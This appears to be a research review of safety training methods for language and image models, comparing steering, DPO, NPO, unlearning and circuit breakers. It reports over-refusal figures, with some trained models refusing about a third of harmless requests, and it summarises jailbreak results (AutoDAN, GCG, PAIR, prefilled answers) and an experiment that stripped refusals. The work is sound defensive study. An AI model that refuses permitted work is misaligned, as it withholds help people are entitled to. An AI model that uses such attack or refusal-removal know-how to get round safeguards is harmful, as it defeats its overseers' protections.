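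The labels "promotion" and "suppression" exaggerate the contrast, because the promotion version also acts against activations associated with wrong answers. For COPA, the best α was at least 20 on all three models in the main experiments. With α at 20 and r at 0.8, AUSteer multiplies an activation associated with wrong answers by −15, reversing its sign and making it much larger. The suppression version only shrinks activations, and the ones it selects have little to do with the answer. Both versions also rely on pairs of good and bad examples. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a developer should promote refusals or suppress harmful answers.

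The number of activations steered also mattered. Accuracy on COPA was 82.8% with fewer than 100 activations steered, 73.2% with 500, and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as without steering. Feng and colleagues explain that different activations favour different output words, so steering many of them also strengthens irrelevant words.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

Vision-language models often describe objects that an image doesn't contain, an error called hallucination. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) uses mixed steering to reduce it. Its method, OSGA, trains one vector on a single image with two descriptions, both written by the model. The good output describes the image accurately, and the bad output mentions absent objects. OSGA then adds the vector to the activations for the image in every new request.

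One example may not be enough to find a good vector, so the loss also penalises distance from an anchor. To make the anchor, a separate image generator generates a picture from the model's own caption, including any objects the model made up. The anchor is the representation of the real image minus that of the generated one, each with its own weight, so it also contrasts something right with something wrong.

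The table shows results, in percent, for LLaVA-v1.5 on 500 images. Recall is the share of the objects in the image that the model mentions.

| Method | Sentences with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Anchor without training | 47.8 | 12.7 | 80.1 |
| OSGA | 28.8 | 7.7 | 77.3 |
| RLAIF-V, a fine-tuning method | 18.1 | 4.7 | 59.2 |

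The model trained with RLAIF-V hallucinated least but also left out many more real objects. OSGA nearly halved both kinds of hallucination error, with a much smaller drop in recall.

With a single training example, the result depends on which example the developer picks. Shi and colleagues chose an image that the model sometimes described correctly and sometimes not. With random images, recall averaged 67.4%. OSGA helped much less on a newer model, Qwen2-VL, where the average of the two error rates fell only from 14.9% to 13.3%. On yes-or-no questions, training could easily overfit and leave the model giving the same answer every time. OSGA always combines promotion and suppression, so these results don't separate their effects.

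### The cost of steering harder

Steering too weakly has no effect, and steering too strongly ruins the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for a small strength α, in a simplified model,

increase in prediction loss ≈ c × α²

where c is never negative. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, so no change could improve it. But in experiments with eleven real models, the loss on web text also rose whether α was positive or negative.

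At extreme strengths, the vector overwhelms the rest of the activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. With the strength α set to 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter" for a vector representing joy, and "algebra" for one representing mathematics. *PIVOT* (2026), a study of steering for tutoring, found that the intended behaviour peaked at moderate strengths, while relevance and fluency dropped sharply at high ones.

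A model can have a higher loss on general text and still do better on a particular task, as the coding and reasoning results show. Steering can also do little harm. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found much more damage across a wide range of behaviours. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

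One precaution is to choose the strongest setting that keeps the loss of ability within a limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested this with Contrastive Activation Addition. With a 1% limit, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both worked and stayed within the limit on new data. A 3% limit raised this to 72.7%, and a 5% limit helped little more. Abilities outside the chosen benchmarks could still get worse, as they can with a retain loss.

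Steering fewer tokens also limits the damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma 2-2B to reduce its toxicity and found that perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) steered only a few prompt tokens and none of the answer. The vector still influences the answer because the model refers back to the prompt as it writes. Its vectors introduced concepts more effectively than vectors applied to every token, and gave a better balance between general ability and resistance to attacks.

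### A temporary change

When a developer stops adding the vector, the model behaves exactly as it did before. So a developer can steer some requests and not others, or correct a bad vector without retraining the model. But steering removes nothing from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run it without the vector. Fine-tuning is harder to undo, because that takes further training or a change to the weights or activations.

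Steering and fine-tuning also change the computation in different places. A layer takes an input x, computes F(x) from it and passes on x + F(x). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes F but leaves the x term unchanged, while steering after the layer acts on the whole sum. Each can therefore produce some changes that the other can't, and training both together worked better than training either alone.

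An ordinary steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the input, so a developer could make it permanent by adding it to a layer's bias, a constant that is part of the weights. It is more limited than DPO, which makes small changes to many neurons that depend on the input and can therefore affect a harmful request more than a harmless one. The steering vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount for both requests unless the developer adds a condition such as capping.

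## Which objective protects against harms absent from training?

A developer can list only a small part of what people might ask a model to do, so training on answers about theft is far more useful if it also stops the model from explaining how to build a bomb. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call it the ripple effect when training on one harm also suppresses others, and they ran more than 100 experiments to see which training methods produce this effect.

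### A hundred requests for training and a hundred for testing

The researchers took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and randomly chose 100 for training. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and a version of Llama without safety restrictions wrote a harmful answer. The training data for every method also included harmless dialogues, but no jailbreaks. They then tested the models on the other 100 requests, both in plain form and with several kinds of jailbreak.

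The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the unseen requests. RMU and circuit breakers disrupt the model's activations on harmful text, while Safe Unlearning combines an NPO-style loss with refusals and a retain loss. The model in the first row was trained only on the harmless dialogues, which can itself weaken a model's safety training.

| Training | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Answer begun by attacker | Perplexity of harmful answers |
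|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.71 |
| Refusal training | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.74 |
| DPO, large beta | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 |
| DPO, small beta | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 |

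Refusal training lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, only from 91% to 78%. DPO lowered it to 42% with a large beta and to 0% with a small beta, and Safe Unlearning lowered it to 1%. Most columns are based on 100 requests, so the small differences among the last four methods mean little.

The next table averages the five kinds of jailbreak, giving each equal weight, and compares the requests used in training with the unseen ones.

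| Training | Llama, seen requests | Llama, unseen | Mistral, seen requests | Mistral, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 73 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Refusal training | 73 | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| DPO, large beta | 27 | 32 | 16 | 19 |
| DPO, small beta | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| RMU | 3 | 6 | 17 | 22 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Every method did almost as well on unseen requests as on seen ones. The small gaps may come from the test requests themselves, since the Llama model trained on neither set was also easier to attack on the unseen set. Refusal training failed against jailbreaks, even for requests used in training. It did protect against plain requests, including new ones. The share that succeeded against Mistral fell from 63% to 25% for seen requests and from 67% to 34% for unseen ones. The methods therefore differ much more in whether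 they protect against jailbreaks than in whether they generalize to new requests.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GCG attacks on unseen requests succeeded 62% to 64% of the time after refusal training and 1% to 5% after Safe Unlearning.

### Suppression matters more than pairing

These results don't favour negative-only objectives over paired ones. DPO with a small beta protected Llama as well as Safe Unlearning did, and Safe Unlearning trains on both refusals and harmful answers. The models in the two DPO rows were trained on the same pairs with the same form of loss, yet jailbreaks succeeded about ten times as often on one as on the other.

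The well-protected models all have high perplexity on harmful answers. A perplexity of 589,000 corresponds to a typical probability of about two in a million per token, so the model is very unlikely to write such an answer however the request is worded. But perplexity is only loosely related to protection. On Mistral, RMU raised perplexity to 4,580 and large-beta DPO only to 39.9, yet RMU did slightly worse against jailbreaks. Perplexity may also exaggerate how far suppression spreads, because the same unrestricted Llama wrote the harmful answers for training and testing, and some of the increase could reflect that model's style. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it is based on what the trained model itself writes.

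*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) reports a similar division in three older models. The researchers attacked Vicuna-7B with jailbreak versions of questions from StrongREJECT, a set absent from training. The attacks succeeded 79.7% of the time before safety training, 66.1% after ordinary fine-tuning for safety and 21.9% after DPO. Fine-tuning left perplexity on harmful answers at 14.2, while DPO raised it to 870,000. But on a second set of questions, DPO raised perplexity only to 270, and attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time. High perplexity is therefore a useful sign of protection, but it doesn't predict the success rate precisely.

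Refusal training can also do much better if it reaches the text of the harmful answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, placed the first few words of a harmful answer after each request and trained the model to refuse from there. Their own method, DOOR, adds NPO:

L = −log p(refusal, after a partial harmful answer) + (2/β) log(1 + R(bad)^β)

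R(bad) is again the ratio to the reference model. This loss uses a β of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2, with the remaining 0.8 on a retain loss. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns use HarmBench requests, which came from outside the training data.

| Training | GCG, new requests | AutoDAN, new requests | Answer begun by attacker | Attack over several turns |
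|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.8 | 54.7 | 52.1 |
| Refusals after partial harmful answers | 14.3 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 9.3 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| Circuit breakers, as released | 4.5 | 0 | 33.8 | 21.3 |

On the new requests, positive-only training matched DPO, and adding NPO improved on both by about four points. Circuit breakers did best, though that model had different training data. Only circuit breakers gave much protection against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Zhao and colleagues think the other methods fail because they never train on long conversations. A method that protects against new subjects may therefore still fail against new forms of attack.

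Zhao and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to its fading weight, which DOOR's refusal term doesn't have. Their measurements fit this account, since DPO made refusals after a partial harmful answer less likely than in the original model.

The experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't show how much protection the negative term gives by itself. When they removed the refusals from Safe Unlearning, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition such as "useruseruser". When they removed the retain loss instead, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. They didn't report attack success rates for either version.

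### Why suppression spreads

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. They used t-SNE to plot the last-layer activations of the original Llama in two dimensions. Plain harmful requests formed one cluster, but adding a jailbreak moved them into new ones. A model trained to refuse the plain requests may therefore fail to refuse the jailbroken versions. Harmful answers, recorded without any request, clustered together and apart from harmless answers, even when they concerned different crimes.

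Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. Answers about buying a weapon and getting past airport security can both include advice to use a false identity. Safe Unlearning also suppressed words specific to unseen requests. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. Common openings became unlikely only in harmful contexts. For example, "Here" kept a probability of 0.93 at the start of an answer about business etiquette in Japan.

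The clusters are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they were present before training and t-SNE can distort distances between groups. A stronger test would suppress answers from one part of the map and check whether protection weakens with distance from it. *PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning private data, supports the idea that suppression spreads through shared representations. It found that suppressing some personal records also affected associated ones, but the spread didn't follow logical links such as who knew whom. When the forget set contained only 5% of the Enron email data, one kind of attack recovered less than 1% of either the suppressed or the associated records. Another kind recovered much of both, so much of the information was still in the model.

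Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the spread damaged harmless knowledge. They wrote 100 harmless questions close to the suppressed material, such as how cash machines work and how a virtual private network can be used legally. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

Their random split of HarmBench is limited because both halves probably contain the same broad kinds of crime. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) separated whole topics instead. They trained on subjects such as violent crime, cybercrime and hate, and tested on illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health. They also used different jailbreak styles in training and testing.

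One study used DPO on about 2,000 examples, with each model's own unsafe answers as the bad outputs and safe answers from other models as the good ones. Across two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, training reduced attack success by 10% to 30%, and the most effective attack style then succeeded about 5% of the time. These rates are uncertain because the judge model agreed with human raters on only 78% of the answers the raters were sure about. The results are good evidence that DPO can protect against attacks on unfamiliar topics, but the study didn't compare it with a method that only trains away from bad outputs.

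### Harms that suppression missed

Zhang, Yang and colleagues looked for the limits of the ripple effect by attacking the Llama model trained with Safe Unlearning. They used 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark covering 16 categories of risk. Many failures involved harms that depend on context. A request to sort people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased result without containing a recognisably harmful fact, and instructions for building a chemical sprayer may be used for farming or for an attack. These failures appeared in categories including discrimination, child harm, privacy and sexual content.

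Open-ended writing was another weakness, mostly under PAIR. Bomb instructions share many materials and steps, but articles denying a genocide can use entirely different arguments. If protection spreads through shared content, it should be weakest where harmful answers have little in common, which fits these failures. A small forget set should therefore protect less against harmful persuasion or discrimination than against weapons instructions.

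### The price in refused harmless requests

Broad suppression can also increase over-refusal. The table gives the rate on XSTest's harmless requests, along with MMLU accuracy, both in percent.

| Training | Llama, over-refusal | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, MMLU | Mistral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 4.0 | 2.8 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| Refusal training | 4.4 | 5.6 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
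| DPO, large beta | 8.8 | 17.6 | 68.0 | 58.9 |
| DPO, small beta | 35.6 | 24.4 | 67.6 | 59.0 |
| RMU | 11.6 | 2.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 5.2 | 10.0 | 68.1 | 59.7 |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6 | 7.2 | 67.4 | 58.9 |

Small-beta DPO and Safe Unlearning made Llama refuse about a third of these harmless requests. Its MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the over-refusal. On Mistral, however, Safe Unlearning gave similar protection with an over-refusal rate of only 7.2%, so the rate depends on the model as well as the loss.

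Circuit breakers seem to offer the best balance on Llama, with 5.2% over-refusal and jailbreaks succeeding about 4% of the time, but the over-refusal figure may understate how often they fail on harmless requests. They answered harmful requests with nonsense more often than Safe Unlearning did, and a count of refusals could miss a harmless request that also drew nonsense. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that the released circuit-breaker models were trained on XSTest prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their own versions using code adapted from the circuit-breaker project, so the same overlap may have lowered their over-refusal figure.

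Harmless requests that look dangerous are useful for training, provided the test uses different ones. When Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward safe answers to harmful requests only, responses became shorter and the model began refusing harmless requests. Adding ordinary and ambiguous requests, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

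DPO's results also depend on the choice of pairs. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a run in which safety reached 100% while accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.8%. The pairs came from standard sampling, and generating them differently reduced the over-refusal. DPO can also reduce over-refusal itself. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), adding DPO to refusal training in Hausa lowered false refusals to 11%, close to the original model's rate, and the model still refused every harmful request. But 94% to 95% of those refusals were of low linguistic quality, because the loss rewards preferring a refusal to a harmful answer and doesn't reward fluency.

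*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with steering on several models. DPO had the lowest attack success rate in most settings, but its effect on over-refusal varied by model. Contrastive Activation Addition, the steering method that averages over many pairs, kept over-refusal closer to the original level. Further fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened DPO's protection substantially.

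A model can become better protected without refusing more harmless requests, even within a single training run. In Zhao and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B runs, attack success dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, and over-refusal then tended to fall as training continued. They suggest longer training helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With DPO, the extra training came with a larger drop on HellaSwag, ending at 47.8% compared with 53.6% for the original model.

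### When listing harms was not enough

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found in *Exclusive Unlearning* that training against a list of harmful answers gave much weaker protection. They applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples and ordinary training to 40,000 medical ones, with no refusal term. If the model's output was close to random, the system replaced it with a fixed refusal.

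Plain harmful requests from other datasets succeeded 0% of the time against all four models. Results differed for jailbreaks. The table shows success rates, in percent, for 100 harmful requests combined with 20 jailbreak prompts.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical examples only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
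| Gradient ascent plus medical examples | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| DPO plus medical examples | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The second row is the fairest baseline, because ordinary medical training removed some of the models' existing safety. Compared with that baseline, gradient ascent roughly halved jailbreak success on three models and barely changed it on OLMo-2-7B. DPO with a beta of 0.3 reduced jailbreak success more than gradient ascent did on all four models.

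Sasaki and colleagues also examined a t-SNE map, but theirs shows the model's state just before it begins to answer. Gradient ascent had disrupted the region containing plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks moved those requests towards ordinary ones, where the model still worked normally. This is consistent with the clusters of answers that Zhang, Yang and colleagues found, because a disguised request can look ordinary while the harmful answer to it resembles other harmful answers. Protection depends on whether training teaches the model to break down when it recognises the request or makes the answer itself unlikely.

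The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one worked better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used an NPO-style loss, refusals and general conversations, with only 100 harmful answers from a single model. Sasaki and colleagues used gradient ascent and a narrow retain set, mostly on smaller models. They also used 400 times as many harmful answers, so a lack of harmful data can't explain their weaker result.

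The retain set may be part of the explanation. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced its medical examples with mathematics problems, jailbreak success after gradient ascent fell from 21.0% to 0.6% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 22.5% to 0% on OLMo-2-1B. A jailbreak written in everyday English probably resembles a medical question more than a mathematics problem, so training on medical examples may preserve more of the model's ability to answer it. But Sasaki and colleagues also changed the balance between the two losses on OLMo-2-1B, and jailbreak success on OLMo-2-7B was 42% in both settings.

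Their own solution avoids listing harms at all. Exclusive Unlearning lowers the probability of text that the model itself generates, whatever the subject, while training on the material to keep:

L = λ × (average log p of the model's own text) + (1 − λ) × (retain loss)

The first term is smallest when the model gives every token the same probability, so it pushes the model towards random output except where the retain loss counteracts it. Because the samples come from the model, the term suppresses the model's most likely outputs most, which works against the squeezing effect.

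With the protection in the last row of the table, OLMo-2-7B kept its medical skills, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%. This could be acceptable in an assistant used only for medicine, but not in a general one. Fine-tuning on just 400 general instructions also weakened the protection, and attacks then succeeded about 40% of the time.

### When the suppressed outputs are refusals

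If suppressing harmful answers on one subject can protect against harm on others, suppressing refusals may have the opposite effect. A developer might have a legitimate reason to remove refusals on one subject, such as building a tool for security specialists. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested for this wider effect using NPO. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one, which earlier researchers had produced by training models to write insecure code.

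Mushtaq and colleagues collected the refusals that Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B gave to requests about either cybersecurity or physical safety, and used them as the bad outputs. The first experiments had no retain loss, but training stopped before MMLU accuracy fell by 3%. The table shows the results of suppressing refusals about physical safety. Each figure is the percentage of requests that a model refused or, for bias and toxicity, answered acceptably.

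| Model and training | Physical safety (target) | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, NPO | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 9.5 |
| Mistral, NPO with retain loss | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 94.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, original | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain loss | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 25.0 |

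The effects of safety training weakened well beyond the target. After NPO, Qwen would guess which of two friends was a religious extremist from their religions alone. Suppressing refusals about cybersecurity weakened other refusals less. On Mistral, it lowered refusals about physical safety from 94% to 64%, but refusals on other subjects changed little.

This difference roughly matches the models' internal representations. Mushtaq and colleagues computed a direction for each subject from activations in an early layer of the original Mistral. The physical-safety direction resembled the activations for all the other subjects, while the cybersecurity direction mainly resembled those for physical safety. That fits the idea that the effects of training spread along shared representations, but two subjects are too few to establish a general rule.

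In one failed attempt, NPO again replaced one form of an output with another. When the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to Qwen, the model stopped refusing in ordinary sentences and began refusing in computer code. When asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it returned a web server's "403 Forbidden" message. The researchers had to train all of Qwen's weights to avoid this.

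To limit the damage, Mushtaq and colleagues added a retain loss on refusals from the other subjects and on harmless instructions. They describe the recovery as large but incomplete, and it was uneven. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned fully, but its score on bias recovered less than a third of what it had lost.

They also used ordinary fine-tuning to train models toward harmful answers on the target subject. The effect spread to other subjects too, but adding a retain loss worked better than it had with NPO. Mistral's score returned to 96.0% on bias and reached 99.0% on cybersecurity, while its refusals about physical safety stayed at 27.7%. Fine-tuning specifies the new behaviour, which NPO doesn't do, and this may have made the change easier to confine. However, fine-tuning reduced general knowledge more. With a retain loss, Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell from 71.7% to 63.0% after fine-tuning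 and to 70.2% after NPO.

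## Do image generators show the same differences?

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a developer mixes each picture with random noise,

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

and trains the model to predict the noise. The value of a falls from nearly 1 at the first time step to nearly 0 at the last, usually step 1,000. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. The likelihood of a finished picture is too hard to compute, because a great many denoising paths could lead to it. The denoising error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual noise, is easy to compute. A lower error on a picture therefore stands in for a higher likelihood.

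### From probabilities to denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues used this substitution in 2023 to turn DPO into Diffusion-DPO. Let d be the denoising error of the model in training minus that of the reference model, on the same noisy picture. The loss is

L = −log σ(β × (d(bad) − d(good)))

where σ is again the logistic function. Strictly, DPO should compare whole denoising paths. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO avoids this with Jensen's inequality, which shows that the average loss over single steps is never smaller than the loss on the whole path. Training on one random step at a time therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss the developer cares about. Beta is usually in the hundreds or thousands here, so its values can't be compared with those for language models.

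Diffusion-DPO inherits likelihood displacement, because its loss depends only on the gap between the model's errors on the good and bad pictures. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that this gap can widen while both errors rise. Its method adjusts each update so that, to a first approximation, the error on the good picture doesn't increase.

Gradient ascent on a diffusion model raises the denoising error on bad pictures, and this error has no upper limit. Deleting the good picture from Diffusion-DPO gives the equivalent of the language-model NPO loss:

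L = −(2/β) log σ(β × d(bad))

Many methods for erasing a concept use no pictures of it at all, only its name. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) gives a loss modelled on one of the earliest, ESD. If c is the original model's prediction for the unwanted prompt and u its prediction with no prompt, training moves the new model's prediction for that prompt toward

u − (c − u)

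With u at (1, 0) and c at (3, 1), the target is (−1, −1), which is the same distance from u as c is, in the opposite direction. The developer specifies only the unwanted concept, but the loss still has a definite target and a minimum of zero, like RMU's. In most methods, the developer also names a replacement. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods train the model to treat the unwanted concept like a chosen anchor concept. Purely negative objectives are therefore as rare for images as for text.

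### Pairs that differ only in the unsafe part

If a developer trains a model away from a picture of a naked woman in a forest, the loss doesn't distinguish the nudity from the woman or the forest. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) pairs each unsafe picture with a safe version of the same scene. Training raises the error on the unsafe picture and lowers it on the safe one, so the effects on the forest should largely cancel. Shared content cancels in the same way when a steering vector is computed by subtracting matched examples.

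To make the pairs for their method, DUO, they generated a picture from the prompt "naked", added noise until only its rough layout survived, and removed the noise again with the prompt "dressed". Simply generating a second picture from a safe prompt often changed the background and the person too. The full loss is

L = Diffusion-DPO + λ × (squared difference between the new and original models' predictions on pure noise)

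The second term preserves the model's general ability. It applies only to pure noise, so that it doesn't also preserve the unsafe content.

Park and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked it in three ways. Two attacks search for unusual prompts that get around the training, and the third uses the model's weights to learn a new token for the forbidden content. DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to produce nudity under every attack. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for ordinary prompts. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs, so lower is better. ESD, UCE and SPM work from the concept's name.

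| Method | FID, nudity removed | FID, violence removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.52 | 13.52 |
| ESD | 14.07 | 16.87 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 14.04 |
| SPM | 14.05 | 13.53 |
| DUO, larger beta | 13.65 | 13.37 |
| DUO, smaller beta | 13.59 | 18.28 |

DUO removed nudity with almost no loss of quality, and resisted the attacks much better than the other three methods. But those methods use words instead of pictures and have no matched pairs. An attacker can avoid a forbidden word by describing the same thing another way, so DUO's robustness may come mostly from training on pictures. Park and colleagues didn't run gradient ascent or an NPO-style loss on the same unsafe pictures, which would have shown how much the safe ones contribute.

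When beta was small, pictures for ordinary prompts became unrecognisable without the anchor but stayed plausible with it. The good pictures alone were not enough to keep training stable, a problem also seen in the language model that learned to repeat "when".

Other researchers have since used close pairs. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses them to erase concepts while keeping the rest of the picture the same, and *D-Fusion* (2025) uses them to make pictures match their prompts better.

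Training on closely matched pairs may also be less effective. In *CHATS*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the generator SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on two sets of human preferences. On prompts for paintings, an automatic judge scored the model 29.03 after training on pairs from two similarly good generators, and 29.83 after training on Pick-a-Pic, a larger, noisier set. They think the first set's pairs differed too little in denoising error to give a clear signal. However, that set was also only about 1% as large, and its pairs were close in quality but not necessarily in layout, so the result is weak evidence about pairs like DUO's.

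### Choosing which steps to forget

Park and Park (2025) directly compare gradient ascent with DPO in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*. They used a celebrity-face generator that takes no prompts and made it forget six training photographs, one at a time. Gradient ascent used only the photograph to be forgotten. DPO used other training faces as the good pictures, so its pairs were not close matches. KTO used the same two kinds of picture without pairing them. SISS, a method designed for this task, combines the forget and retain sets in one loss.

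Park and Park also tested whether training should cover the whole denoising process. The noisiest steps determine a picture's general content, the middle steps determine which individual face appears, and the last steps add fine detail. Their selective version trains only on steps 250 to 750 and filters the error to keep only its coarse patterns. The aesthetic score in the table is an automatic rating of the pictures the model produces when given a moderately noisy copy of a forgotten photograph to reconstruct.

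| Loss | FID | FID, selective | Aesthetic score | Aesthetic score, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 359.8 | 375.2 | 3.08 | 3.70 |
| SISS | 23.4 | 23.7 | 4.09 | 5.52 |
| DPO | 20.6 | 21.2 | 5.13 | 5.61 |
| KTO | 23.5 | 23.6 | 5.36 | 5.47 |

The original model had an FID of 30.3. Gradient ascent destroyed the generator even though Park and Park restored the original model after each photograph. The other three losses improved FID, probably because they include further training on the faces to keep. KTO did almost as well as DPO, so pairing seems to matter little here. We can't tell from this experiment whether training on the faces to keep or the fading weights in DPO and KTO prevented the collapse, because gradient ascent had neither.

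Selecting steps and frequencies made the reconstructions look better under every loss, but gradient ascent's results were still poor. Three chatbots rated the realism of SISS's reconstructions between 0 and 0.22 out of 1 without this selection, and between 0.50 and 0.83 with it. Better reconstructions also help protect privacy, because a visibly damaged picture can reveal that a developer has deleted something.

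Park and Park found that the noisiest steps, from 750 to 1,000, matter most for pictures that a generator has memorised together with a prompt. Training with SISS on those steps alone made Stable Diffusion forget 45 such prompts faster and more completely.

### Generators that work in a few steps

Many deployed generators are distilled, meaning a developer has trained them to produce an image in one to eight steps when the original model needed 50 or more. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that Diffusion-DPO is poorly suited to these models. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the model's prediction of the finished image. Some distilled models compute that image prediction with a different formula, so the two errors are no longer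 proportional.

Their method, CePU, replaces the denoising error in Diffusion-DPO with a consistency error. A few-step generator should make the same guess at the finished picture from two versions of it with slightly different amounts of noise, and the consistency error is the squared difference between the two guesses. CePU also adds a retain loss that keeps the model's guesses for safe prompts close to its original ones. The derivation drops the terms that link distant steps, so Patel and colleagues describe the result as a heuristic.

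They made close pairs the same way as DUO and used them for all the preference-based methods. The table shows how many exposed body parts a detector found in images generated from six sets of attack prompts not used in training. It also shows how much the images for harmless prompts changed, on a perceptual scale where 0 means no change. SafetyDPO is another unlearning method based on DPO, while ESD and FADE don't use preferences.

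| Training | SD-Turbo, detections | SD-Turbo, change | DreamShaper, detections | DreamShaper, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 876 | 0 | 3,120 | 0 |
| ESD (one version) | 33 | 0.48 | 648 | 0.27 |
| FADE | 147 | 0.11 | 57 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 60 | 0.16 | 260 | 0.08 |
| DUO | 98 | 0.08 | 301 | 0.05 |
| SafetyDPO | 16 | 0.14 | 217 | 0.10 |
| CePU | 6 | 0.08 | 130 | 0.08 |

CePU gave the best overall balance, although part of its advantage may come from the retain loss. FADE removed more nudity than CePU on DreamShaper but changed harmless pictures about five times as much. Diffusion-DPO still eliminated 93% of the detections on SD-Turbo, so the mismatch weakens it but doesn't make it useless.

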